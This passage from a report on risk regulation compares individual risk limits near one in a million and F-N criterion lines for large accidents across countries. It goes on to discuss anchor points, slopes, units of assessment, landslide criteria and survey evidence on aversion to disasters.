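| Chemical plants, Flanders | 10⁻⁶ per year, death | Residential areas | Limit | 10⁻⁶ |
| Animal drugs in food, US | 10⁻⁶ per lifetime, cancer | Consumers | Floor | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
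| Hazardous waste sites, US | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per lifetime, cancer | People exposed to the site | Target range | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Industrial air pollutants, US | 10⁻⁶ per lifetime, cancer | Most exposed person | Trigger for further rules | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Industrial air pollutants, US | 10⁻⁴ per lifetime, cancer | Most exposed person | Usual ceiling | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Carcinogens at work, US | 10⁻³ per working life, cancer | Workers | Risk that counts as significant | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
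| Reactor accidents, US | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | Average person within a mile | Goal | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Reactor accidents, US | 0.1% of the cancer risk from other causes | Average person within ten miles | Goal | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Normal operation of nuclear sites, US | 1 millisievert per year | Members of the public | Limit | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Space launches, US | 10⁻⁶ per launch, death or serious injury | Any member of the public | Limit | 10⁻⁴ with 100 launches |
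| Ships, international | 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ per year, death | Passengers | Ceiling and floor in guidance | 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ |
| Existing dams, Australia | 10⁻⁴ per year, death | Person most at risk | Guideline limit | 10⁻⁴ |
| New dams, Australia | 10⁻⁵ per year, death | Person most at risk | Guideline limit | 10⁻⁵ |
| Aircraft systems | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each type of failure | Everyone on board | Design requirement | 10⁻⁶ for ten hours of flying |

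The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, defined its safety goals in 1986 as a share of the risks people already face. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year. The NRC decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of a quick death for the average person living within a mile of a plant, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. It applied the same percentage to the yearly cancer death rate of about 2 in 1,000, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC uses these goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, not as limits that each plant must meet.

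A goal defined as a share of other risks changes when those risks change. Accidental deaths in the United States have risen since the 1980s, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC recalculated its goal today, it would allow more risk from reactors for reasons unrelated to nuclear power.

The NRC is less strict about normal operation. Each licensed site may expose a member of the public to 100 millirem (1 millisievert) per year, which NRC (1996) equates with a lifetime risk of 3.5 × 10⁻³, 35 times the top of the EPA's range for waste sites. The annual risk is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the goal for quick deaths from accidents. Actual doses near nuclear plants are far lower, but the limit again shows that agencies in the same country, and even rules within one agency, do not follow a common standard of one in a million.

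These figures may change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due within 18 months, and to reconsider its assumption that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. Without that assumption, the calculated risk from 1 millisievert could fall sharply or disappear, although people would receive the same dose. The goal for quick deaths would hardly change, because only very high doses kill quickly.

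The limit for aircraft systems is a thousand times smaller than one in a million, but it covers only one possible failure during one hour of flight. In the past, serious accidents occurred about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for at most one such accident per 10 million hours in new designs. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a catastrophe, and divided 10⁻⁷ per hour equally among them to get 10⁻⁹ for each. A passenger who flies ten hours a year then has a yearly risk of 10 × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁶, from all these failures together. For a pilot who flies 800 hours a year, the risk is 8 × 10⁻⁵.

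Space launches also have a limit of one in a million, but it applies to a single launch and counts serious injuries as well as deaths. If a site had 100 launches a year and the same person faced the maximum risk each time, that person's yearly risk would be one in 10,000. That is unlikely because rockets and flight paths vary, but the limit does not stop yearly risk from growing with the number of launches.

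For industrial air pollution, American law requires the EPA to consider further rules if the most exposed person has a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more. The EPA normally regards a lifetime risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 as acceptable, and then considers costs and other factors when deciding whether to reduce it. This ceiling is equivalent to a yearly risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The Dutch limit of one in a million per year is therefore closer to the EPA's ceiling than to the American threshold of one in a million over a lifetime.

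Limits on risk are higher for workers. In a 1980 case described by the US National Academies, the Supreme Court suggested that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 from work is significant. The average American job carried a higher risk of death from work, 2.9 in 1,000 over 45 years, according to 1984 figures.

### Why the number recurs

Regulators may agree because they started from the same death rates. Duijm made much the same argument as the Dutch, using Danish statistics. The lowest death rate, among girls aged 6 to 12, was slightly below 10⁻⁴ per year, and Duijm concluded that an extra 10⁻⁶ per year, about one percent of that rate, was low enough.

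But regulators used different percentages of different death rates. The Dutch took 1% of the death rate among children, and the NRC took 0.1% of the risks from accidents and from cancer. HSE's figure is 0.01% of the average risk of death from any cause. Yet the results all lie between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, so at least one regulator probably had a suitable answer in mind when choosing the percentage. The Dutch derivation would also require a lower limit when fewer children die, but the limit has stayed the same.

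Another explanation is that people already live with risks of this size. The practice of judging industrial risks against others in people's lives goes back to Chauncey Starr, who proposed it in 1969. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, Starr distinguished voluntary from involuntary risks. The ICRP used the example of public transport. Gibson's figures give 3 deaths per 100 million hours of bus travel, which is a yearly risk of 9 × 10⁻⁷ for someone who spent 30 hours a year on buses and 9 × 10⁻⁶ for someone who spent 300. This is almost exactly the ICRP's range.

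However, the comparison depends heavily on which everyday risk the regulator picks. Travelling by car caused 57 deaths per 100 million hours, so 300 hours of driving carried a risk of death of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Regulators can use everyday risks to justify almost any limit between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. These risks explain why nobody proposed 1 in 100 or 1 in a trillion, but not why so many regulators chose one in a million.

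Regulators also copied one another. The evidence is strongest in the United States, where the EPA took the figure from the FDA while the two agencies were trying to align their methods. The US Army later set its limit for deployed soldiers at 10⁻⁴, partly because that was the top of the EPA's range, according to *Military / radiation "acceptable risk" numbers*. In Europe, Helsby and White relied on earlier opinions rather than new evidence. The international guidance for ships has the same ceiling for passengers and the same floor as HSE's framework. The Danish authorities commissioned Duijm's review to see what other countries did. Each new adopter makes the figure look better supported, though the adopter may have added no new reasons for using it.

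Copying explains how the number spread, but not why the first regulators chose it or why it lasted. The most convincing explanation for both is that most well-run plants could meet it without much difficulty. Environment Project 112 recommended 10⁻⁶ partly because plants with good safety measures could realistically comply. Gibson likewise expected that companies could usually meet a sensibly chosen criterion.

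A calculation by Helsby and White shows how this could happen. They began with a target for workers of 2 deaths per 100 million hours, or 1.75 × 10⁻⁴ over a full year, and took this as the frequency of a toxic release. They assumed that the wind was equally likely to blow in any of twelve directions and that the gas would kill one in ten of the people it reached. A neighbour's risk is then 1.75 × 10⁻⁴ × 1/12 × 0.1, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Under these assumptions, which were only illustrative, a plant that met the target for its workers came close to one in a million for its neighbours.

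The exceptions also fit this explanation. The Australian guideline for existing dams is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the Dutch limit for homes near chemical plants. Background death rates and everyday risks don't explain the difference, because they are much the same for people who live below an old dam and people who live beside a chemical plant. But strengthening an old dam can be very expensive, and nobody can move the dam or the town below it at short notice. For new dams, where engineers can still change the design, the figure is 10⁻⁵. The Dutch made similar allowances when they gave existing chemical plants until 2010 to get from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, and when they proposed an individual limit of 10⁻⁵ for floods.

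## Why limits on large accidents differ by orders of magnitude

Britain and the Netherlands both use a figure of one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death. But for accidents that kill ten or more people, the British line permits a frequency 100 times as high as the Dutch line does. The ratio is 1,000 for accidents with 100 or more deaths and 10,000 for those with 1,000 or more.

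The British line has less authority than the Dutch one had. In 2001 HSE set a single point, a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. In its now withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE assumed that this point lay on a line with a slope of −1, which its Risk Assessment Policy Unit had confirmed. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 10⁻², the line is F = 10⁻²/N. Inspectors could use it to judge how much evidence an operator had to provide about further safety measures. According to the same guidance, Britain had adopted no criterion for societal risk apart from the original point.

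The table shows the highest frequency per year that various rules permit. Most of the figures come from *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey that Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the US Federal Railroad Administration. The Dutch limit for plants was in the national rules until 2024.

| Rule | What it applies to | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more | 1,000 or more |
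|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous goods, Britain | Community near a port, road or railway | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Major hazard sites, Britain (extended line) | One site | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous installations, Hong Kong | One installation | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Dams, US federal agencies | One dam | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Liquefied natural gas plants, US | One plant | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
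| Natural gas on railways, US (proposed) | Whole route | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Chemical plants, Flanders | One plant | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Transport of dangerous goods, Netherlands | One kilometre of route | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Chemical plants, Netherlands | One plant | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Plants and transport, Switzerland | One plant, or 100 metres of route | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

A risk that one country considers negligible can exceed another country's limit. The British committee that set the transport line also drew a lower line, 10⁻⁴/N, below which it considered the risk negligible. An accident that kills 100 people with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year falls below that lower line, but its frequency is five times what the Dutch line for plants permits.

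Expected deaths express the gap as a single number. A plant whose curve followed the British line exactly from 10 to 1,000 deaths, with no smaller or larger accidents, would cause an average of one death every 18 years. A plant that followed the Dutch line in the same way would average one death about every 5,000 years.

### The example plant under different rules

The example plant just meets the Dutch limit for individual risk. It has accidents with ten or more deaths at a frequency of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, and with 100 or more at 10⁻⁵ per year. The next table shows these frequencies divided by the permitted ones, so a value above 1 means the plant exceeds the line.

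| Line | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, sites | 0.11 | 0.1 | Passes |
| Hong Kong, and US gas plants | 1.1 | 1 | Narrowly fails |
| Flanders | 1.1 | 10 | Fails |
| Netherlands and Switzerland | 11 | 100 | Fails |

The American dam agencies and Hong Kong use the same numbers in their limit lines but would assess the example plant slightly differently. The agencies plot the frequency of each accident separately, whereas Hong Kong plots the total frequency of all accidents with N or more deaths. For each of the plant's three accidents, frequency times deaths is 10⁻³, so all three points would lie exactly on the agencies' line. Hong Kong's method adds the frequencies of the medium and large accidents, and the total for ten or more deaths exceeds the limit by a tenth.

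### The anchor point and the slope

Dividing the British line by the Dutch one gives (10⁻²/N) ÷ (10⁻³/N²) = 10N, so at 1,000 deaths the British limit is 10,000 times higher. How much of that gap comes from the lines' different slopes depends on where the comparison starts. If both lines are extended back to one death, they differ there by a factor of 10, and the slopes contribute the remaining factor of 1,000. But the Dutch line only starts at ten deaths, where the two already differ by a factor of 100. Measured from there, the slopes contribute only another factor of 100.

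The position of a line depends on its anchor point, and regulators have chosen anchor points in different ways. Both British lines derive from an existing risk at Canvey Island that ministers had accepted. The line for sites is ten times stricter than the line for transport because HSE applied the Canvey frequency to accidents with 50 deaths instead of 500. The Dutch line began as a policy choice for LPG stations.

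People's tolerance of a risk is good evidence that they accept it only if they knew about it. In 1984 the engineer Robert Whitman plotted the risks of existing engineering projects and suggested that the public had accepted about 10⁻² expected deaths per year from a project. Critics replied that the public had not known about these risks or about ways to reduce them. This objection is weaker for Canvey Island, where the risk had received public scrutiny, but the island's residents could hardly accept that risk on behalf of other towns.

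When Sandia proposed a limit for natural gas on American railways, it had no accepted site to base it on. It used the limit from NFPA 59A, an American standard for liquefied natural gas plants, partly because that limit fell in the middle of those it had surveyed. But Sandia had plotted limits for whole plants on the same graph as limits for a kilometre of railway or 100 metres of tunnel. If it had converted them all to the same unit, a different limit might have been in the middle.

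Under international guidance for ships, regulators instead use economic data to derive a separate line for each type of ship, so oil tankers and container ships can have different limits.

Flanders and Hong Kong show the effect of slope on its own. Both permit accidents with ten or more deaths at a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, but Flanders uses a slope of −2 and Hong Kong a slope of −1. Hong Kong therefore permits accidents with 1,000 or more deaths 100 times as often. Experts also describe the same slope differently. The Federal Railroad Administration reports that specialists usually consider a slope of −1 neutral towards large accidents, while the guidance for ships recommends that slope to reflect aversion to them.

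Both places also reject any accident that could kill more than 1,000 people. In Hong Kong, the permitted frequency therefore drops from 10⁻⁶ at 1,000 deaths to zero at 1,001. Sandia points out that a frequency of exactly zero is hard to prove. The cut-off also makes a permit depend on a precise estimate of how many people the worst accident would kill, which analysts can rarely give.

### What counts as one activity

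Suppose a British chemical site uses its full allowance of 10⁻⁴ per year for accidents with 100 or more deaths, and its owner then sells it in parts to ten companies. HSE's criterion applies to each company separately, so each may now use the full 10⁻⁴. The town next door could face such accidents at a combined frequency of 10⁻³ per year, ten times the original limit, even though every company complied.

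Splitting a site may also make its accidents smaller, because each company stores less. If each accident killed ten people instead of 100, the British line would allow each company to have such accidents at a frequency of 10⁻³ per year. Expected deaths from the whole site could then rise from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ per year, a factor of ten. Under the Dutch line, they could rise from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, a factor of 100, because the line is steeper. A steep line is meant to favour many small accidents over one large one, but it also gives operators a stronger incentive to divide their sites on paper.

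A limit for each site also does not cap the national total. In the late 2000s Britain had about 1,400 major hazard sites. If the risk at every site had been exactly at the limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths, the country would have had such an accident every three and a half years on average. HSE estimated that about 50 sites exceeded the limit, which implies that those sites alone would cause such an accident at least once a century on average.

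Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) is trying to close a similar gap in its planning advice. Its *Amendments to Guidance on Technical Land-use Planning* (2026) proposes a new section explaining cumulative risk: several similar developments side by side can create an unacceptable societal risk even if each would be acceptable alone. For example, ten small housing schemes near a plant might each pass, although together they would expose as many people as a large estate that the authority would reject. HSA would consider the details of each development and published methods, such as one that HSE introduced in 1999 to score the risk to a proposed development.

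Transport has no natural unit for a limit. The Dutch limit applies to each kilometre of route, the Swiss limit to each 100 metres, and the guidance for ships to each vessel. The British committee considered everyone in a community near the route. The Dutch limit for a kilometre of route is ten times the limit for a plant, so 100 metres of Dutch railway has the same allowance as a whole chemical plant.

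In the table of limits, the Dutch transport rule and the American rail proposal both have a limit of 10⁻⁴ per year for accidents with ten or more deaths, but the Dutch limit applies to each kilometre and the American limit applies to the whole route. If every kilometre of a 100-kilometre railway were exactly at the Dutch limit, such accidents would have a total frequency of 100 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻² per year, which is a hundred times what the American proposal would allow.

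Sandia deliberately chose a limit for the whole route. A limit per kilometre allows more deaths on a long route than on a short one, and can even encourage a detour, because every extra kilometre adds to the allowance. Sandia also criticized the Dutch practice of assessing only the most dangerous kilometre, which ignores the risk along the rest of the route.

But a limit for the whole route can also be unfair. If the same gas trains pass through two identical towns, both face the same danger, yet the regulator could demand more safety for the town on the longer route. A company could also unload the gas halfway and treat the journey as two routes, each with a full allowance. A limit per kilometre makes more sense if the aim is to protect every town equally. To control how many people the gas trade kills, the regulator would need a limit on the total across all routes.

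The consultancy DNV GL proposed using several units at once. It consulted 232 experts and representatives across Europe and found that countries did not manage the transport of dangerous goods consistently. It recommended a limit for the most exposed communities, a level of expected deaths per tonne of goods above which a company would have to justify the transport, and a target for expected deaths from all such transport. It wanted these to be guidelines rather than rigid rules.

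### Who counts among the dead

The number of deaths on an F-N graph also depends on whom the analyst counts. *International Comparison on the Application of Societal Risk Criteria* (2012), which draws on experience in Europe, the Americas, the Middle East and the Far East, reports that countries differ in whom they count and that the choice can change the results significantly.

Flanders excludes people who work at the plant, and the Dutch line covers only people outside it, while Hong Kong's guidelines cover the whole population. An accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year might kill eight neighbours and 12 plant workers. If everyone counts, N is 20 and the Dutch formula permits a frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, so the accident is 40 times too frequent. If only the neighbours count, N is eight and the Dutch line does not apply.

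The reasons for leaving workers out are that they chose the job, are paid for it, and are protected by other safety laws. But their deaths add to the size of a disaster, so a rule that excludes them limits only part of the death toll. Excluding them affects the results most at plants with many workers and few neighbours.

### Guidelines and binding limits

A government can more easily adopt a strict line if officials may allow risks above it. The Dutch line was never binding, and officials had already relaxed it in practice by the late 1990s. But legal force explains only part of the difference between countries. The Swiss line is just as strict as the Dutch one, and Swiss authorities require operators to reduce a risk above it. The British line is much more lenient, even though HSE did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk either. The weak legal force of the Dutch line helps to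 explain how the country could keep it, but is less helpful in explaining why the government chose those numbers.

Britain considered giving societal risk a more formal role. In April 2007 HSE consulted, for a government task group, on using information about societal risk in decisions about site safety and nearby development (*Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*). HSE's *Societal Risk*, a briefing for a group of technical advisers set up afterwards, covers questions of method that HSE still had to settle before it could introduce an explicit system.

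American dam agencies avoid the words "tolerable risk" and call their line a reference line. The case for reducing or studying the risk is stronger for dams above the line than for those below it. The agencies chose this wording because risk estimates are uncertain and other considerations affect the decision. A dam above the line may therefore stay in use while engineers study it, whereas Hong Kong's guidelines class a plant above the same line as unacceptable.

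### Hazards that already exist

Regulators are often more lenient towards existing hazards, because removing them costs more than preventing new ones. France makes this explicit in the table that governs permits for hazardous plants. The ban on possible accidents that would expose more than ten people to the most serious effects is absolute only for new plants. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, an existing plant can have up to five such possible accidents in the rarest frequency class once its operator has taken all measures to reduce the risk.

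The distinction between new and existing plants also helps to explain the British line, which originated with industrial sites already operating beside a town. It explains the Dutch line less easily, because authorities compared both new and existing plants with that line. A regulator that wants one line for both has to make it either so strict that many old plants fail or so lenient that new plants meet it easily.

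### How Hong Kong's landslide line spread

A line can also be applied where the conditions behind it no longer hold. In Hong Kong, landslides from engineered slopes had killed people and caused public anger for decades. In 1998 the consultancy ERM proposed criteria for landslide risk to the city's Geotechnical Engineering Office, taking the upper line, 10⁻³/N, from the city's rules for hazardous installations. ERM treated landslides like an industrial hazard because it expected residents to hold the government responsible for allowing homes below dangerous slopes.

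ERM chose 500 metres of hillside as its unit, because about as many people lived below such a stretch, mostly in tower blocks, as lived around an industrial plant. Routine assessments included landslides up to the size expected once in 1,000 years. ERM recommended the line as a guideline and a starting point for public consultation, and said more work was needed on public attitudes and costs.

Landslide specialists in Australia and Western Canada adopted the line. Since 2005, such criteria have influenced decisions at more than 50 places in Western Canada at risk from landslides or floods in steep creeks. But the hazards there were mostly natural, and they threatened single-family houses rather than tower blocks. Analysts also included rarer and larger events, usually up to those expected once in 2,500 years and sometimes up to those expected once in 10,000. As a result, even a site with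 only one building in danger fell into the unacceptable zone or the zone where risk must be ALARP.

To meet the criteria, engineers designed barriers and channels that typically cost between several million and tens of millions of Canadian dollars, which many towns could not afford. At six of the sites, protection would have saved more than one life per century on average, but only two had received funding by about 2020. Some towns were offered smaller sums and did not know how to spend them, because their plans contained only expensive structures, not cheaper measures such as warning systems. The strict limit probably delayed protection in these places.

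Some engineers in Western Canada conclude that the line reflects a special aversion to landslides that their society does not share. The funding decisions are weak evidence for this because they show what governments were willing to pay for, and wealthier towns were better at winning grants, whatever their residents thought of the danger. The criticism of the line's origin is stronger, since ERM chose the line's position, unit and range of landslides for Hong Kong. The engineers would keep the line as a reference but choose protective measures mainly by cost per life saved.

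### Why individual limits differ less

Individual limits avoid most of these choices. An individual limit covers the death of one person, so it has no slope and needs no anchor point at a particular number of deaths. A regulator doesn't have to decide whose deaths to add up, or how many deaths a country should accept from an industry in total, and can compare the limit with the risks people face anyway.

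The choice of unit also matters less for individual risk. People living beside a railway are endangered only by the nearest stretch of track, so the length of the route hardly affects their individual risk. The Dutch can therefore use the same limit of 10⁻⁶ per year for plants and transport routes, although they needed two different lines for group risk.

Risks from several plants can still accumulate at one house, but an analyst can add them up, and usually only a few plants are close enough to matter. Regulators also have to decide how the hypothetical resident behaves. HSA assumes the person is always at home and indoors 90% of the time, while the Dutch definition assumes the person has no protection at all.

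Individual limits vary between jurisdictions. NFPA 59A allows most buildings used by the public where the individual risk is up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, fifty times the Dutch limit for homes, but its limit for schools and hospitals is 3 × 10⁻⁷. Hong Kong's individual limit of 10⁻⁵ is ten times the Dutch one. For accidents that kill 1,000 or more people, Hong Kong permits a frequency 1,000 times the Dutch limit.

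## Whether many deaths at once should count for more

A regulator who draws a steep criterion line treats a death in a disaster as worse than a death in an ordinary accident. If each plant has only one possible accident, a line with a slope of −1 allows every plant the same number of expected deaths per year, however many people its accident would kill. A line with a slope of −2 allows a plant whose accident would kill 100 people only a hundredth as many expected deaths per year as a plant whose accident would kill one.

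In *F-N Criterion lines*, the risk consultant Høj converts these weights into money. If preventing a single death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of −2 values each death in a 100-death accident at 700 million. The accident then counts as a loss of 70 billion francs, compared with 0.7 billion for 100 separate deaths. An accident with 1,000 deaths would count as 7 trillion francs. Høj notes that the world economy produces less than 100 trillion a year.

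Supporters of giving extra weight to many deaths at once argue that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths themselves. If 100 people die in separate accidents across a country, their towns continue much as before, but if they all die in one village, the survivors may lose their school, their employer and most of the people who could have helped them recover. A large accident can also overwhelm hospitals and rescue services, reduce trust in the authorities, and reveal that similar plants are more dangerous than anyone thought. The US president and vice president travel separately for a related reason, since the government could replace one of them far more easily than both.

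Opponents answer that each victim loses one life, whether or not others die in the same accident. Suppose that a safety budget could prevent either one expected death from accidents that kill 100 people or ten expected deaths from everyday accidents. A slope of −2 implies that the single death counts as 100, so the regulator would spend the money on preventing the large accidents, and on average nine more people would die.

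Dying together can even do less harm than dying separately. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but if they all take the defective plane, almost no one in the family will be left to grieve. The family and the government can both be right, because they would lose different things. Concentrated deaths do extra harm when they destroy something the victims kept going together, such as a government or a village.

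This harm may justify some extra weight, but a factor of 100 needs much stronger evidence than the general observation that disasters have wider effects. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents directly instead of using the slope to represent them. Some of the effects are also already in the figures. For example, the number of deaths should include people who would die because the hospitals were full.

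### Accidents as signals

The number of deaths may also be a poor guide to an accident's wider effects. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) examined proposals to treat the social cost of an accident that kills N people as proportional to Nᵅ, usually with α above 1. They concluded that the evidence did not justify any formula based on the number of deaths alone, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble.

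Two cases from earlier in this report fit their argument. The Schweizerhalle fire killed nobody, yet it led Switzerland to write a new ordinance on major accidents. Four deaths in Lyme Bay led Britain to license providers of adventure activities. Both accidents convinced people that the existing controls were inadequate. A crash with many more victims might change little if its cause was familiar and engineers already knew how to prevent it.

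If so, a steep slope misplaces the extra weight, because it gives more to a large accident that would reveal nothing new and none to a small one that would reveal a widespread fault. It is also unclear whether the signal should count as a harm. An accident that exposes a fault in 50 similar plants lets their operators correct it, which may save lives. The public reaction becomes harmful when it goes beyond what the new information justifies, or when people lose trust in institutions they still need.

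### What people choose in surveys

Another argument for steep slopes is that the public wants them. In 1975 the NRC wrote that people seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. Many agencies have since given extra weight to large accidents for this reason, but *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) found no evidence that lay people wanted this.

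One of the most detailed tests was done for London Underground, which reviewed how it valued safety after a fire at King's Cross Underground station killed 31 people in 1987. The company expected about half of all deaths on its network to occur in accidents that killed ten or more people, so any extra weight for such accidents would have greatly affected its spending. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes the study, which Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes carried out in 1994 with 30 focus groups of people who used both the Underground and cars.

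The researchers asked participants whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Of the 222 who answered, 67% disagreed and 20% agreed. Those who disagreed may have thought separate accidents were worse, or that the two were equally bad. In a more informative question, participants compared two safety schemes that would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, one by preventing large accidents and the other by preventing small ones. The scheme for small accidents was preferred by 46% and the one for large accidents by 23%, while 31% thought the schemes equally good.

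Participants who preferred one scheme then said how many deaths the other would have to prevent to be equally good. On average, they valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. The researchers later decided that a simple average of such ratios was misleading. If half of a group values X twice as highly as Y and the other half does the reverse, the average ratio is 1.25 in favour of X, but also 1.25 in favour of Y. A method that avoids this problem reduced the London result from 0.98 to 0.79.

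In the discussions, some participants doubted that money could do much to prevent large accidents, because each has a unique and unpredictable cause. The question told them to assume both schemes would work equally well. If they did not believe this, their answers partly reflect doubts about prevention rather than views on how bad disasters are.

Later British surveys gave similar results. In 1998 only 20% of participants thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Then a train crash at Ladbroke Grove, in London, killed 31 people and received heavy press coverage. When researchers repeated the survey with a new sample that included more regular rail users, the share rose only to 23%.

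*Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) used larger samples, with 1,033 people interviewed at home and 1,957 surveyed online. Participants valued preventing a passenger's death in a large collision 1.18 times as much as preventing one in an accident with a single victim, but the study found no significant premium for large accidents. The victim's behaviour mattered much more. Participants valued preventing the death of an adult who took a shortcut across the tracks 0.41 times as much as that of a passenger who had behaved responsibly.

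The earlier surveys had already helped to change policy. In 1994 British Rail began using a value of £2 million per death prevented, based on expert opinion, for risks that affected many people who had little or no control over them, and for risks that were already high. This was 2.8 times the value used for roads. In 2003, after the 1998 survey and its repeat, the rail industry adopted the road value for all accidents. However, societal risk still carried some extra weight in the test of gross disproportion. The rail regulator's rule of thumb was a factor of 1 to 2 where individual risk was low and there was no societal risk, and a factor of 3 where there was some societal risk.

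Studies from other countries mostly agree. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, participants gave deaths in a large accident less weight than the same number of deaths spread over smaller ones. Three results showed the opposite and three were mixed. In one of the 13, Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose the small accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

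In an experiment on road accidents, Rheinberger estimated that the perceived harm of an accident rises with the number of deaths to the power of 0.84. An accident that kills six people therefore counts as about 4.5 deaths in separate accidents. With the weights implied by a slope of −2, it would count as 36. Participants said afterwards that they held the authorities responsible for frequent small accidents but regarded rare large ones as chance events.

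In the first of the three exceptions, people answered questions about nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths, which they may fear more than road crashes. In the second, 22 senior French officials showed a strong aversion to large accidents. They were responsible for local safety, so they may have been thinking of the inquiry that follows a disaster. In the third, participants judged whether it was better to sacrifice one person to save 99 others or to let each of the 100 face a 1% risk of death. Of the 118 participants, 100 approved of the sacrifice, but in a later study 42 out of 53 chose to share the risk.

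Wording also affects the answers. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

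All of these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. Participants may also have been unable to feel the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000, so their answers may reflect limited imagination more than considered judgement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths is far worse than the certain loss of 200 people, although the expected deaths are the same, and that people wrongly neglect such risks. His argument is strongest for catastrophes that would destroy most of a country, which few surveys have studied. For accidents as large as industrial plants can cause, regulators have little basis in the surveys for claiming that the public wants a slope of −2.

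### Evans and Verlander's objection to criterion lines

A regulator who has good reasons to give large accidents extra weight may still be wrong to use a criterion line. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Whether a plant passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line.

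A regulator applying the British line, F = 10⁻²/N, could reject one plant and approve another that kills five times as many people on average. Imaginary plant A has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The limit for 100 deaths is 10⁻⁴, so plant A fails. Its expected deaths are 100 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.015 per year. Imaginary plant B could have accidents of every size from 1 to 1,000 deaths, and its curve runs just below the line throughout, so it passes. Its expected deaths are the sum of the frequencies F(N) from N = 1 to N = 1,000, which is 10⁻² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 per year.

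Aversion to large accidents does not explain this result. If the regulator counted the harm of each accident as the square of its deaths, an accident with 100 deaths would be 10,000 times as bad as an accident with one. Plant A would then score 1.5 per year and plant B about 20, so plant B would look even worse relative to plant A than when every death counts equally.

Evans and Verlander consider inconsistency the more serious problem. Two plants that are each just tolerable should also be just tolerable together if the regulator doubles the allowance. In an example adapted from Evans and Høj's *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (2023), one plant has an accident that kills ten people, with a frequency of 10⁻³ per year, and another has an accident that kills 100, with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year. Both lie exactly on the British line.

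For the pair, the regulator doubles the line to 2 × 10⁻²/N. Accidents with ten or more deaths have a total frequency of 1.1 × 10⁻³, which is 55% of the permitted 2 × 10⁻³. Accidents with 100 or more deaths have half the permitted frequency. Together, the plants seem well within the limit, although nothing about them has changed. If the accidents at both plants were 50% more frequent, the regulator would reject each plant separately but approve the pair. This differs from the problem of a company splitting its site to gain a second allowance, because here the regulator has adjusted the allowance fairly.

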